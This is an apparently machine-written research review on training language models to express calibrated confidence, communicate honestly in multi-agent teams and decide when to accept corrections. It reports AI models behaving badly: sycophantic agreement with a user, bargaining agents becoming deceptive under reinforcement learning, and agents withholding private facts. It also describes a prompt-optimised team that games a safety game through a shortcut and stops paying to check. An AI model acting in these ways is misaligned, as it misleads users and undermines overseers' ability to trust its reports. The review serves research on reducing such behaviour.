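Since 2025, researchers have used simulated listeners to improve the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained a vision-language model to predict which of two images people prefer. A frozen listener sees the images and the model's reasoning, but not its final choice. If $p$ is the probability that the listener gives to the image people really preferred, the reward is

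$$r = r_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\max(0,\,p-0.5).$$

The first term is 1 if the formatting is correct and the second is 1 if the choice is correct; otherwise each is 0. A correct choice adds 0.5 to the reward, and reasoning that makes the listener 90% confident in that choice adds another 0.2. Convincing the listener of the wrong image adds nothing.

On the standard test, training with the listener raised accuracy only from 67.2% to 67.4%. On images from newer generators, it raised accuracy from 72% to 76%, and the share of answers that contradicted the model's own reasoning fell from 10.1% to 8.3%. Replacing the reasoning with a fixed sentence lowered the listener-trained model's accuracy by six points but did not lower the ordinary model's, so training with the listener had made the model's answers depend more on its written reasoning.

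*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) has the listener predict the speaker's behaviour instead of the truth. The speaker answers a question that contains a cue, such as the user's own opinion. The listener reads the speaker's reasoning and predicts what it would have answered without the cue. A program then compares the prediction with the speaker's actual answer without the cue. If the prediction is wrong, the speaker rewrites its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, and training makes the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely. This requires no human labels, because the predictions are checked against the speaker's own behaviour.

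In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a donut that her husband was saving, and said she thought it wasn't. The model gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and didn't mention her opinion in its reasoning. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was wrong, wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and still agreed with her. The answer was just as sycophantic, but a reader could now see that the user's opinion had influenced it. On a set of logic questions, training raised the share of influenced answers that the listener detected from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

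Rewriting worked better than reinforcement learning alone, which took over ten hours to reach a score that rewriting reached in two. But the method barely helped with cues against an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. Training on cues also didn't carry over to predicting the model's answers to ordinary related questions.

The reward can also depend on how a whole conversation changes a simulated listener's beliefs. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a model playing a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. Another model estimates the buyer's beliefs about the house before and after the conversation, and the seller loses reward if those beliefs have become less accurate. The penalty therefore covers misleading hints as well as outright lies. When people rated 60 dialogues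 for deception, their ratings correlated more closely with this measure of belief change (0.79) than with any of four alternative measures.

Training reduced the deception score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.42 to 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Task success fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice, although it is a drop of nearly a quarter. Simply fine-tuning on a filtered set of dialogues lowered the deception score to 0.25 with no loss of success.

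### Training the listener too

All of these listeners stay fixed while the speaker learns. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) gives one reason for this, using a game in which a speaker writes summaries and a listener answers questions from them. Because the listener can't adapt, the two can't develop a private code, so the speaker has to keep to ordinary language.

A listener that learns might stop believing a speaker that bluffs, but this doesn't help much if the payoffs reward the wrong behavior. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models bargain over groceries, each given its own price limit. Reinforcement learning on each side's profit made the models better at bargaining but less honest. When buyer and seller trained together, the seller became aggressive and took more of the gains, and the two sides together ended up worse off than untrained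 models.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained two agents one after the other. The first agent answers part of a task and passes on its answer with a probability $c$ that it is right. Its reward for the probability is $1-(Y-c)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The researchers then freeze this agent and train a second one to use its reports. To find where the second agent relies on the probability, they hide it, see which of the agent's words become more or less likely, and give those words extra weight in training. Across web search, logic and mathematics, this improved accuracy and calibration for both agents.

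Shi, Hussing and Globus-Harris (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, found that agents solve mazes better when they exchange probabilities than when they exchange only proposed moves, but that the benefit can disappear when the probabilities are biased. This is a good reason to calibrate the speaker first. However, when the speaker and listener are trained in sequence, the speaker never responds to the trained listener. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested a speaker and a listener that learn together while both gain from accurate acceptance, which in theory is the most promising case for honesty.

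### Choosing the listener and the price of an error

The designer of such a game has to decide whom the listener should represent. A single frozen model needs little compute, but a speaker can adapt to its peculiarities, so the final test should use a different model and, if possible, people. Training against several kinds of listener probably also helps. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), speakers trained against a mixture changed listeners' beliefs more on new cases than speakers trained against one type. But they were rewarded for changing beliefs, and some learned to anticipate counterarguments and to use weak evidence more carefully. A varied audience makes whatever the speaker learns more general, including manipulation, so the reward has to favor honesty before a better listener is useful. *Towards Strategic Persuasion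 with Language Models* (2025) also trains a speaker against a frozen listener, much as LACIE does, but rewards it only for persuasion.

The listener's knowledge should match the situation that the speaker will face. A listener that sees only the phrasing suits trivia, where the person asking has no other information. It is less suitable for advice, where a recommendation can sound good and turn out badly. *RLHS* (2025) therefore shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they judge. In three advice-giving tasks and an experiment with people, training on these judgments served users better than training on immediate reactions, and users remained satisfied. A developer worried about invented details would need a listener or program that checks each claim, because a listener cannot detect them when the answer is blanked out.

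The remaining choice is how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The workers in the LACIE study scored 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, lost 1 for accepting a wrong answer, and lost 0.5 for rejecting a right one. Under those rules, accepting pays off when the chance $p$ that the answer is right satisfies

$$p-(1-p) > (1-p)-0.5p,$$

which means $p$ above 57%. If accepting a wrong answer cost 10 points, as it might with a drug dose, the cut-off would be 88%.

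LACIE's training pairs can't encode this difference, since they record only which response is better. A developer can raise the penalty for confident errors indirectly, by using more pairs in which a confident wrong answer loses, or by lowering the listener's threshold so that mildly confident errors also count as accepted. To value accuracy more, the developer could drop the pairs in which a wrong answer wins and add pairs in which a confident right answer beats a doubtful wrong one. Reinforcement learning allows explicit penalties, and *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over every possible cut-off, without using a listener. A speaker trained this way states a probability, so a doctor and a quiz player can each apply their own cut-off to the same answer.

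## Rewarding several agents for one shared answer

If a speaker and a listener earn the same reward, the speaker gains nothing by misleading the listener, and both can learn at the same time. *Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle in a method called collaborative self-play, which trains a model by having copies of it answer questions as a team.

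### One asker and two helpers

The team has three members, all played by the same model, Gemma2-9b. The asker receives a question but has no search tool, so it passes the question to two helpers. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of biomedical abstracts. Each helper decides whether to search, then labels its reply as an answer or a hedge. The asker reads both replies and their labels, then gives the team's final answer.

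In one example, the question is where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One helper searches, finds a passage about the Forges de Pompey near Nancy, and answers with that name. The other guesses Australia without searching and labels the guess a hedge. The asker chooses the Forges de Pompey.

Every member gets the same reward:

$$r = \text{answer quality} - \delta \times \text{number of searches}$$

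Answer quality measures how well the final answer matches the known correct one, and $\delta$ is a small penalty that discourages needless searches. The formula has no term for hedging. But if a helper presents a guess as an answer, the asker may choose it over a teammate's good search result, which lowers the whole team's reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues train the model by reinforced self-training. The model plays many rounds, they fine-tune it on the highest-scoring ones, and it plays again. But some of those rounds score well by luck. Suppose each search lowers the score by 0.05 and the team plays 20 rounds on one biomedical question. In ten rounds both helpers hedge, and the team is right twice. In the other ten the PubMed helper searches while the Wikipedia helper hedges, and the team is right eight times. The two lucky guesses score 1.00 each, while a correct round with a search scores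 only 0.95, so training on the highest-scoring rounds would teach the model to guess.

To avoid this, the researchers group the rounds by their sequence of actions, ignoring what the replies say, and average the reward within each group. Guessing then averages 0.20 and searching averages 0.75. They pick the sequence with the highest average and train on its best round, or skip the question if that average is too low. Each turn becomes a training example, so from this question the model would learn to search when it has PubMed and hedge when it has Wikipedia. If the model already knew the answer, the rounds without a search would have the higher average, and it would learn not to search.

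*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes the same precaution with ambiguous questions. "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" could refer to the men's team or the women's. If the assistant assumes the question is about the men's team, it scores well whenever the simulated user happens to mean that, so the researchers average the score for each sequence of actions over both meanings. The reward subtracts a penalty for every clarifying question and every word of the answer, and the prompt states the size of each penalty. Asking raises the expected reward when it improves expected accuracy by more than the penalty for the question. After training, Gemma 2 9B switched between guessing, asking and listing several answers as the penalties changed, even for penalties it hadn't seen in training.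 Strong models with only a prompt failed to adapt this way.

### When a hedge shows who knows less

To find out when the shared reward gives hedging its intended meaning, Eisenstein and colleagues analyse a simpler game between the two helpers. Each either searches and answers, or guesses and hedges. Helper 1's search finds the right answer with probability $\alpha_1$ and helper 2's with probability $\alpha_2$, while a guess by either is right with probability $\beta$. If only one helper searches, the asker uses its answer. Otherwise the asker picks a reply at random. In each cell, helper 1's reward comes first, and $\bar\alpha$ is the average of $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$:

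| | Helper 2 searches | Helper 2 hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Helper 1 searches | $\bar\alpha-\delta,\ \bar\alpha-\delta$ | $\alpha_1-\delta,\ \alpha_1$ |
| Helper 1 hedges | $\alpha_2,\ \alpha_2-\delta$ | $\beta,\ \beta$ |

Here each helper's reward falls only with its own search, whereas in training the team's reward falls with every search. The equilibria are the same either way, because neither helper controls the other's searching.

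Suppose helper 1 has the better tool, each helper settles on one action, and there are no exact ties. The theorem states that the game has a single equilibrium if and only if

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 + 2\delta \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha_2 < \beta + \delta.$$

If $\alpha_1 > \beta+\delta$, helper 1 searches and helper 2 hedges in that equilibrium. If even the better tool improves on guessing by less than it costs, both hedge. If neither condition holds, there are two equilibria, and either helper may be the one that searches.

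The factor of 2 in $2\delta$ comes from the asker's random choice between answers. If helper 2 is already searching and helper 1 joins in, the asker uses helper 1's answer only half the time. The team's accuracy therefore rises by half the difference between the tools, and this has to exceed $\delta$, the penalty for a search.

With search accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, a guess accuracy of 0.3 and a search cost of 0.05, the rewards are:

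| | Helper 2 searches | Helper 2 hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Helper 1 searches | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.90 |
| Helper 1 hedges | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.30, 0.30 |

Helper 1 earns more by searching, whether helper 2 searches or hedges. When helper 1 searches, helper 2 earns 0.90 by hedging and 0.65 by searching, because its search would only add a worse answer that the asker might choose by mistake. In the only equilibrium, helper 1 searches and helper 2 hedges, so a hedge correctly shows which helper knows less.

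If the search accuracies are instead 0.8 and 0.75, the rewards become:

| | Helper 2 searches | Helper 2 hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Helper 1 searches | 0.725, 0.725 | 0.75, 0.80 |
| Helper 1 hedges | 0.75, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.30 |

If helper 2 is searching, helper 1 earns 0.75 by hedging and only 0.725 by searching too, so it hedges even though it has the better tool. Helper 2 keeps searching because it would earn only 0.30 if it hedged too. It is also stable for helper 1 to search while helper 2 hedges, so a hedge shows only which helper the team relies on. The team loses just five points of accuracy in the worse equilibrium, but the model learns to hedge when it could have found the better answer. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore recommend complementary tools, so that one is clearly better for any given question. Wikipedia and PubMed roughly meet this condition.

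The table leaves out bluffing. Suppose helper 2 in the first example guesses and labels the guess an answer. The asker sees two confident replies and picks one at random, so the team's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.60, and helper 2's reward falls with it. If helper 2 instead earned a point each time the asker chose its reply, the same bluff would raise its reward from 0 to 0.5.

### From the team to a model working alone

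Eisenstein and colleagues trained their model on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, and PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects. Training in all three roles updates the same model, so the researchers could then test it without teammates. The trained model was much better at deciding when to search, and its hedges matched its accuracy more closely. Both improvements carried over to Natural Questions and EntityQuestions, two datasets it hadn't trained on.

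Testing the model alone matters because a shared reward doesn't guarantee that words keep their usual meanings. As in Garrido-Merchán's two-word code, a team could do equally well if "hedge" meant "I'm sure", as long as the asker knew this. Such a code would make the model look badly calibrated once it worked alone. But the labels are still as coarse as the accept-or-reject verdicts of LACIE's listener.

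The method also needs an answer key. If the team were rewarded for a user's approval instead, its members could be honest with each other while convincing the user of something false. Even with an answer key, the reward doesn't depend on whether the asker labels its final reply an answer or a hedge. The helpers have a reason to be open about their doubts, but the asker doesn't, so any honesty towards the user has to carry over from the helpers' role. A joint reward can also lead agents to approve each other's work without checking it.

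### What a team's success says about its messages

A team can also succeed without communicating. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), each agent chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only a teammate can find out which, by paying a fee and giving up a reward of its own. It can then post a warning. Malenfant automatically rewrote the prompt for Muse Spark 1.1 to raise the model's score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents paid to check fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

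The model had found a shortcut. The most attractive option in these games was always the unsafe one, so an agent could succeed by avoiding it. When Malenfant made safety unrelated to attractiveness, success fell to 12.5%, and when the least attractive option was the unsafe one, it fell to zero. This experiment changed the prompt, not the model's weights, but training on team success would reward the same shortcut.

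How the team divides its reward also affects each member's incentive to search or check. In Eisenstein and colleagues' game, every member receives the full value of a correct answer. If helper 1 received only a share of that value but still bore the full penalty for searching, it would stop searching in the first example once its share fell below one twelfth, because its search raises the team's accuracy by 0.6 and carries a penalty of 0.05. Malenfant told models what share they would receive and found that GPT-5.6 Sol switched to checking at almost exactly the point where checking began to increase its own reward. Claude Fable 5 showed an equal understanding of the payoffs but made 98% of the checks that would reduce its own reward. Models differ in how closely they follow such incentives before any training on them.

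A shared outcome also gives little information about which messages helped. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares rewarding the shared outcome with rewarding individual messages. Agents have to find the best of four options from a table of ratings, but each sees only part of the table. A program calculates how much each reported rating raises the probability that teammates should give to the correct option. If a report raises it from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates, the report is worth two bits, because each doubling counts as one bit.

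A report earns this reward only if it is true and the speaker has evidence for it. A lucky guess earns nothing, and the program penalizes invented ratings. It doesn't penalize a true report that temporarily makes the correct option look worse, since otherwise agents would learn to withhold inconvenient facts.

The researchers then tested the models on seven other collaboration tasks. These are the average scores:

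| Model | Untrained | Rewarded for the team's result | Rewarded for messages and their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

The detailed rewards worked better for all three models. Some of the advantage may come from also rewarding agents for choosing well and adding up the ratings correctly. The effect on openness was mixed. On one test, Qwen3-8B disclosed 74.3% of its private facts, up from 68.5%, but across three tests and all three models, a check found withheld information in 18.7% of conversations, about the same as the 18.5% before. The method also relies on a program that knows the whole table. For open-ended questions, such a program is harder to provide than an answer key.

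### Better answers without better confidence

Several methods train models to reason well together but don't reward them for expressing the right amount of confidence. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to discuss a problem over several turns. A separate model scores each answer by estimating the chance that it is correct, and an agent's reward combines the score for its own answer with the scores for everyone's later answers. After training on language-inference questions, a team of three improved from 67.7% to 72.0% on school maths over three turns, while an untrained team fell to 64.0%. But when agents trained on maths worked alone, they were about as accurate as before training, at around 61%.

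*Learning from Self-Debate* improves a model even when it works alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model write several solutions to a maths problem, then show it two of them and ask for a final answer. Each solution gets +1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't. Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 61.6% accuracy in five-agent debates and 56.3% alone, compared with 53.6% and 52.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning on correctness. But a wrong answer gets −1 whether the model sounds certain or doubtful, so the reward gives it no reason to express doubt.

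Fan and colleagues found that rewarding agents only for correct answers can worsen their calibration. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. Their calibration reward penalises the same gap. When two agents handled successive parts of a search question, training them only for correct answers raised accuracy from 41.5% to 47.5% but worsened the Brier score from 0.41 to 0.45. On questions with four steps, accuracy rose from 6.1% to 17.2% while the Brier score worsened from 0.31 to 0.67. Adding rewards for calibration, and training the second agent to use the first one's confidence, lowered the Brier score on these questions to 0.17 and raised accuracy to 20.2%. On logic and maths, however, training only for correct answers improved the Brier score.

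A shared reward gives agents much less reason to report their confidence accurately when teammates can check the work, because the team then depends less on those reports. When Fan and colleagues hid the first agent's confidence from the second in the fully trained system, accuracy on search questions fell from 59.0% to 50.0%. In maths, where the second agent could check the solution for mistakes, accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 77.4%.

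## Using dialogue trees to teach when to change an answer

A reward for a team's final answer gives little information about where a discussion went wrong. Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT), which Stengel-Eskin and colleagues developed after LACIE, gets this information by trying several replies at each turn and following each one to the end of the conversation. PBT scores every turn against an answer key, so unlike a debate, it doesn't need a judge to pick a winner.

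### Growing and scoring a tree

Two small models, Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B, each answer a TriviaQA question without seeing the other's answer. The researchers separated them because the model that answered second otherwise tended to adopt its partner's answer, even when it would have given a different one alone. If the answers differ, the models argue for up to four turns, including the two opening answers. One model plays the persuadee and replies twice to the same message, once prompted to be accepting and once prompted to resist. The other plays the persuader and replies three times, once arguing from logic, once appealing to emotion, and once presenting itself as credible. Each reply starts its own branch, which ends as soon as the models agree.

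A turn earns a point if its answer is right, plus all the points earned by the turns that follow from it:

$$s(y)=\text{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'\in c(y)} s(y')$$

Here $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if turn $y$ gives a right answer and 0 otherwise, and $c(y)$ is the set of direct replies to it.

The paper illustrates this with a question about the only singer to have recorded three James Bond themes. The persuadee opens with Shirley Bassey, which is right, and the persuader opens with Paul McCartney. The rest of the tree looks like this:

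| Turn | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, persuadee accepts | Agrees that it was McCartney, which ends the branch | 0 |
| 3, persuadee resists | Insists on Bassey | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| 4, persuader uses logic | Switches to Bassey | 1 |
| 4, persuader uses emotion | Switches to Bassey | 1 |
| 4, persuader claims expertise | Insists on McCartney | 0 |

Two replies to the same message form a training pair if they give different answers, and the higher-scoring one is preferred. On turn 3, the reply that insists on Bassey scores higher than the one that gives in, which teaches a model to keep a right answer. On turn 4, each reply that switches to Bassey scores higher than the one that claims expertise, which teaches a model to give up a wrong answer. A separate model filters out pairs whose answers differ only in wording, such as "Shirley Bassey" and "Ms. Bassey". A reply that doesn't name the right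 answer, such as a bare "I disagree", can still score well if it leads to right answers later.

Pairs that reward resistance are more common, so the researchers discard some to balance the two kinds. They then fine-tune a model on the preferred replies and train it further on the pairs with DPO. The trees come from models with 7–8 billion parameters, but the researchers also use them to train a model with 70 billion.

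### A scoring rule that can punish a good concession

The rule works on this tree, but it can fail when the models swap their opening answers. Suppose the persuadee opens with McCartney and the persuader with Bassey. The persuadee should now concede, but that ends the conversation, so the concession earns only its own single point. If the persuadee insists on McCartney, the persuader gets three more replies, and each one that sticks with Bassey adds a point to the score of the wrong turn. In this invented example, the persuader sticks with Bassey in two of the three:

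| Persuadee's reply | Own point | Points from later replies | Sum | Average per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes that it was Bassey | 1 | None, as the branch has ended | 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| Insists on McCartney | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

Insisting scores 2 points and conceding scores 1, so this pair would train a model to reject a valid correction. If the persuader has a 50% chance of keeping its right answer in each reply, the stubborn reply scores higher in 50% of such cases, the concession scores higher in 12.5%, and the rest are ties. The stubborn reply scores higher more often as the persuader defends the right answer more reliably, reaching about 90% of cases when the persuader keeps its answer 80% of the time.

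In a four-turn tree, this error always favours resistance. Giving in to a wrong answer scores 0 and keeping a right one scores at least 1, so the rule handles bad advice correctly. It also handles the last turn correctly, because no later turns can inflate the scores. Both pairs that teach acceptance in the paper's illustration come from the last turn. Longer conversations would make the error worse, since more turns could add to a stubborn reply's score.

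Dividing each sum by the number of turns it covers would rank the concession first, as the last column shows, but the paper describes no such correction. Its filter checks only that the answers differ, and balancing the pairs only changes how many of each kind there are. Neither step checks that the preferred reply was right, so unless the code contains a further step, some of the training pairs reward stubbornness. There may be few such pairs if the small models that generated the trees often abandoned right answers.

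### Balanced and one-sided training

PBT taught models both to accept good corrections and to resist bad ones. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues compared it with training on only the resisting or only the accepting pairs. They measured resistance with FARM, a dataset of dialogues designed to persuade a model of false claims. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the misinformation in 60.8% of cases before training and 22.7% after PBT. Its accuracy after the challenge "Are you sure?" rose from 40.1% to 73.4%, eliminating the drop the challenge had caused.

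Resist-only training protected even better against misinformation, with an adoption rate of 15.1%. But on the balanced test, where half the challenges are right, it reduced accuracy from 58.0% to 32.2%, while PBT raised it to 74.6%. A developer who tested only for misinformation would therefore have chosen a model that handled a mix of good and bad advice much worse than the untrained one. Accept-only training made the model too ready to accept challenges. Across Llama-3.1-70B and two smaller models, PBT raised average accuracy on the balanced test from 48.9% to 63.9%.

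The researchers also had Llama-3.1-70B discuss questions with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, the team's accuracy differed by 8.7 percentage points depending on which model spoke first. The weaker model often persuaded the stronger one to abandon a right answer. PBT largely removed this effect and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. Models trained on trivia also worked better together on commonsense questions.

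These models date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current systems. But later work has reproduced the failure of one-sided training.

### What makes the trained model change its answer

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the probabilities a PBT-trained model assigns to its current answer and to the proposed alternative best predicted whether it would switch. The model tends to switch when the first probability is low and the second is high. How confident the replies sounded and how uncertain the base model was were much weaker predictors.

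A model that compares two answers is harder to mislead because it can ignore a false one that sounds confident, whereas the listener in LACIE could judge an answer only by its tone. Comparing answers may also explain how dialogues between small models could train a much larger one. If the pairs teach a model to compare answers, it doesn't need to learn new facts from them, and a larger model has better probabilities to compare. In a mixed team, this lets the stronger model keep more of its right answers and the weaker one give up more of its wrong ones.

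The drawback is that the model can be no more accurate than those probabilities. If it gives a wrong answer an 80% probability and the right one 10%, a user who supplies the right answer will probably fail to persuade it, however good their reasons. Questions that invite common misconceptions are a particular risk, because a model may have seen the false answer more often than the true one. PBT would then make the model defend the misconception more firmly.

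A better rule would also consider who is speaking. In the same example, suppose the user is an expert who is 20 times as likely to propose an answer when it is true as when the model's answer is true. The odds in favour of the expert's answer are then

$$\frac{0.10\times 20}{0.80}=2.5,$$

so the model should switch, even though it started out eight times as confident in its own answer. PBT's dialogues between two anonymous models give it no reason to learn this.

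Stengel-Eskin and colleagues caution that a model may say it agrees with an argument without changing its view, and that a stubborn model may be frustrating to talk to.

### Training against scripted persuasion

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested balanced training on multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and safety. They used a script to argue against the model's answer for three turns, correcting the model if it was wrong and misleading it if it was right. After each turn, they asked the original question again but left this check out of the conversation. The check may reveal when a model says it agrees but hasn't changed its answer.

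For training, GPT-4o-mini wrote an ideal reply to each argument, refuting the misleading ones and accepting the corrections. The researchers then used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B to prefer these replies to its own, and to choose the right answer afterwards. The table shows how often each version of the model accepted valid corrections and how often misleading arguments talked it out of a right answer:

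| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety: accepts correction | Safety: misled | Knowledge: accepts correction | Knowledge: misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.7% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| Told to be cautious | 87.3% | 81.1% | 98.6% | 94.8% |
| Trained only to resist | 1.2% | 0.7% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
| Trained to do both | 70.3% | 14.0% | 89.4% | 73.5% |

After resist-only training, the model almost never changed its answers to the safety questions. Balanced training worked very well on those questions but much less well on the knowledge questions, where the model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers.

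The difference makes sense if the model decides by comparing the answers. On a safety question, it can often recognise the safe option without weighing any argument, and training improved its accuracy before any persuasion from 72% to 89%. On the knowledge questions, its initial accuracy stayed at about 37%, so it usually couldn't tell a correction from a mistake. Giving the small models an argument made little difference. Repeating a wrong answer changed 76% of their right answers across both kinds of question, compared with 73% for a logical argument.

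Larger models had trouble too. GPT-4o, a leading model of its time, gave up 51% of its right answers to knowledge questions after three misleading turns. On the safety questions it lost only 12%, but it accepted only 26% of valid corrections.

### Changing less often or choosing better

A model can keep more of its right answers just by changing its answers less often. To distinguish this from better judgment, *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) presents a model with scripted peers who are unanimously right or unanimously wrong. It measures *resistance*, the rate at which the model keeps a right answer, and *receptivity*, the rate at which it adopts a right answer after an initial mistake. All the mitigations it tested fell along one frontier, where more resistance meant less receptivity.

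PBT shows the same trade-off outside trivia. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, gave the released 8-billion-parameter PBT model another model's objections to answers on mathematics, science, code and other subjects. It kept 38.7% of right answers, compared with 23.6% for the Llama model it started from, but accepted only 69.5% of valid objections, compared with 84.2%. The average of the two rates barely changed, from 53.9% to 54.1%. A scoring rule that favours resistance would push a model in this direction, but a model trained on short factual answers may also lack reliable probabilities to compare on a long problem. The test doesn't separate these explanations.

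Abbasloo and Cheng propose a different kind of training, in which a model objects to its own answers. After answering a question, the model switches to a separate context and argues against its answer as strongly as it can, whether the answer is right or wrong and without access to the answer key. It then returns to its original role and judges whether the objection's answer is correct before giving a final answer. Training rewards only the answering role, so the model gets no reward for raising weaker objections.

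If the program that checks the answers can't read the first answer or the ruling, the model gets −0.75, whatever else it gets right. Otherwise, the reward is

$$R=\beta\,c_{\text{final}}+0.4\,c_{\text{ruling}}+c_{\text{first}}-0.5\,(\text{surrender})-0.5\,(\text{stubbornness}).$$

Each $c$ is 1 if that step is correct and 0 otherwise. Surrender is 1 if the model gives up a right answer and ends on a wrong one, and stubbornness is 1 if it meets a right objection and still ends on a wrong answer. The multiplier $\beta$ is 1, or 2 when the first answer and the objection are both wrong and the model has to find the right answer itself. If the ruling matches the final answer, the main outcomes are:

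| Situation | Good decision | Bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, objection wrong | Keeps the answer: 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4 | Gives it up: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| First answer wrong, objection right | Changes the answer: 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | Refuses: −0.5 |

The good decision earns 1.9 points more in both situations. Unlike PBT's sum, this reward can't score a stubborn reply higher than a correct concession.

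### What arguing with itself taught the model

Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B on checkable reasoning questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time. They then tested them on 327 new questions with objections from 17 different models. Every version of a model received the same first answers and the same objections, so only its decisions could differ:

| Model | Keeps right answers | Accepts right objections | Average |
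|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 53.4% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on accuracy alone | 51.7% | 85.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own objections | 89.4% | 58.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-2 9B, untrained | 24.8% | 93.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained on accuracy alone | 22.3% | 94.6% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B, trained on its own objections | 89.4% | 63.0% | 76.2% |

After training on accuracy alone, the models were as easy to talk out of a right answer as before. Training on their own objections made both models better at choosing when to change an answer, Gemma by 17 points on average and Qwen by 5. But much of Qwen's change was a shift towards keeping its answer, and after training it rejected more than 40% of valid objections.

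At these rates, the trained Qwen makes more good decisions than the untrained one only if its own answer is right in more than about 42% of disagreements. It would probably be right that often when a student questions it. The untrained version would do better as a small model working under an expert who is usually right.

Developers can adjust this balance through the reward. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2, Qwen accepted 64.8% of correct objections and kept 84.1% of its correct answers. The average of the two hardly changed. Requiring a ruling without rewarding it had a similar effect. The reward terms mainly determine how readily the model accepts objections, while its improved judgment seems to come from practice answering after an objection.

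The content of the objection also matters. This training raised Qwen's accuracy after an objection by 5.9 points on nine public benchmarks. The gain was only 2.7 points when the researchers replaced every objection in training with the same vague complaint about rigour, which named no error and proposed no answer. When the larger Qwen3-14B wrote the objections, the gain was 5.1 points, so a stronger opponent was no better than the model itself.

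The training also helped when the objections continued. Over three rounds, the trained Qwen answered correctly every time on 70.0% of questions, up from 50.2% before training. For Gemma, the share rose from 6.5% to 48.1%.

Abbasloo and Cheng also applied their method to the Llama model behind the released version of PBT. The resulting model kept 56.4% of right answers and accepted 63.2% of valid objections, an average of 59.8%, almost six points better than PBT. Their method had an advantage in this comparison because they trained on reasoning problems like those in the test, while PBT's data was trivia. Their version of Llama had also become better at answering the questions, with an accuracy of 59.2% instead of 47.1%, which would help it recognise bad objections. Their method also needs an answer key, so it is not yet known whether it would work for open-ended advice.

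### Second thoughts and misleading peers

Agents sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to persuasion. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) has five agents answer a question independently, then compares how they respond to reconsidering alone and to seeing their peers' answers. It counts a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. This control is worthwhile because 295 of the changes made after agents saw only their peers' positions ended on an answer that no peer had given. Without it, a test would count what may be ordinary inconsistency as an effect of social pressure.

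*Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that how much a model may write before answering determines whether pushback makes it sycophantic or helps it correct itself. Even a challenge that contains no information can be useful if the model has room to reason. A low score on an "Are you sure?" test could therefore partly reflect a limit on reply length, so researchers who compare models should give them all the same limit.

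Reasoning also seems to help in training. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) rewards a model for how it reasons when a user pushes it towards a wrong answer. It reports gains of 31.9% to 46.4% over the same model's sycophantic behaviour, with only minor losses on code, maths and general knowledge. Prompts that told the model to check for incorrect information gained only 1.6% to 3.6%, and Tan and colleagues' cautious prompt also achieved little.

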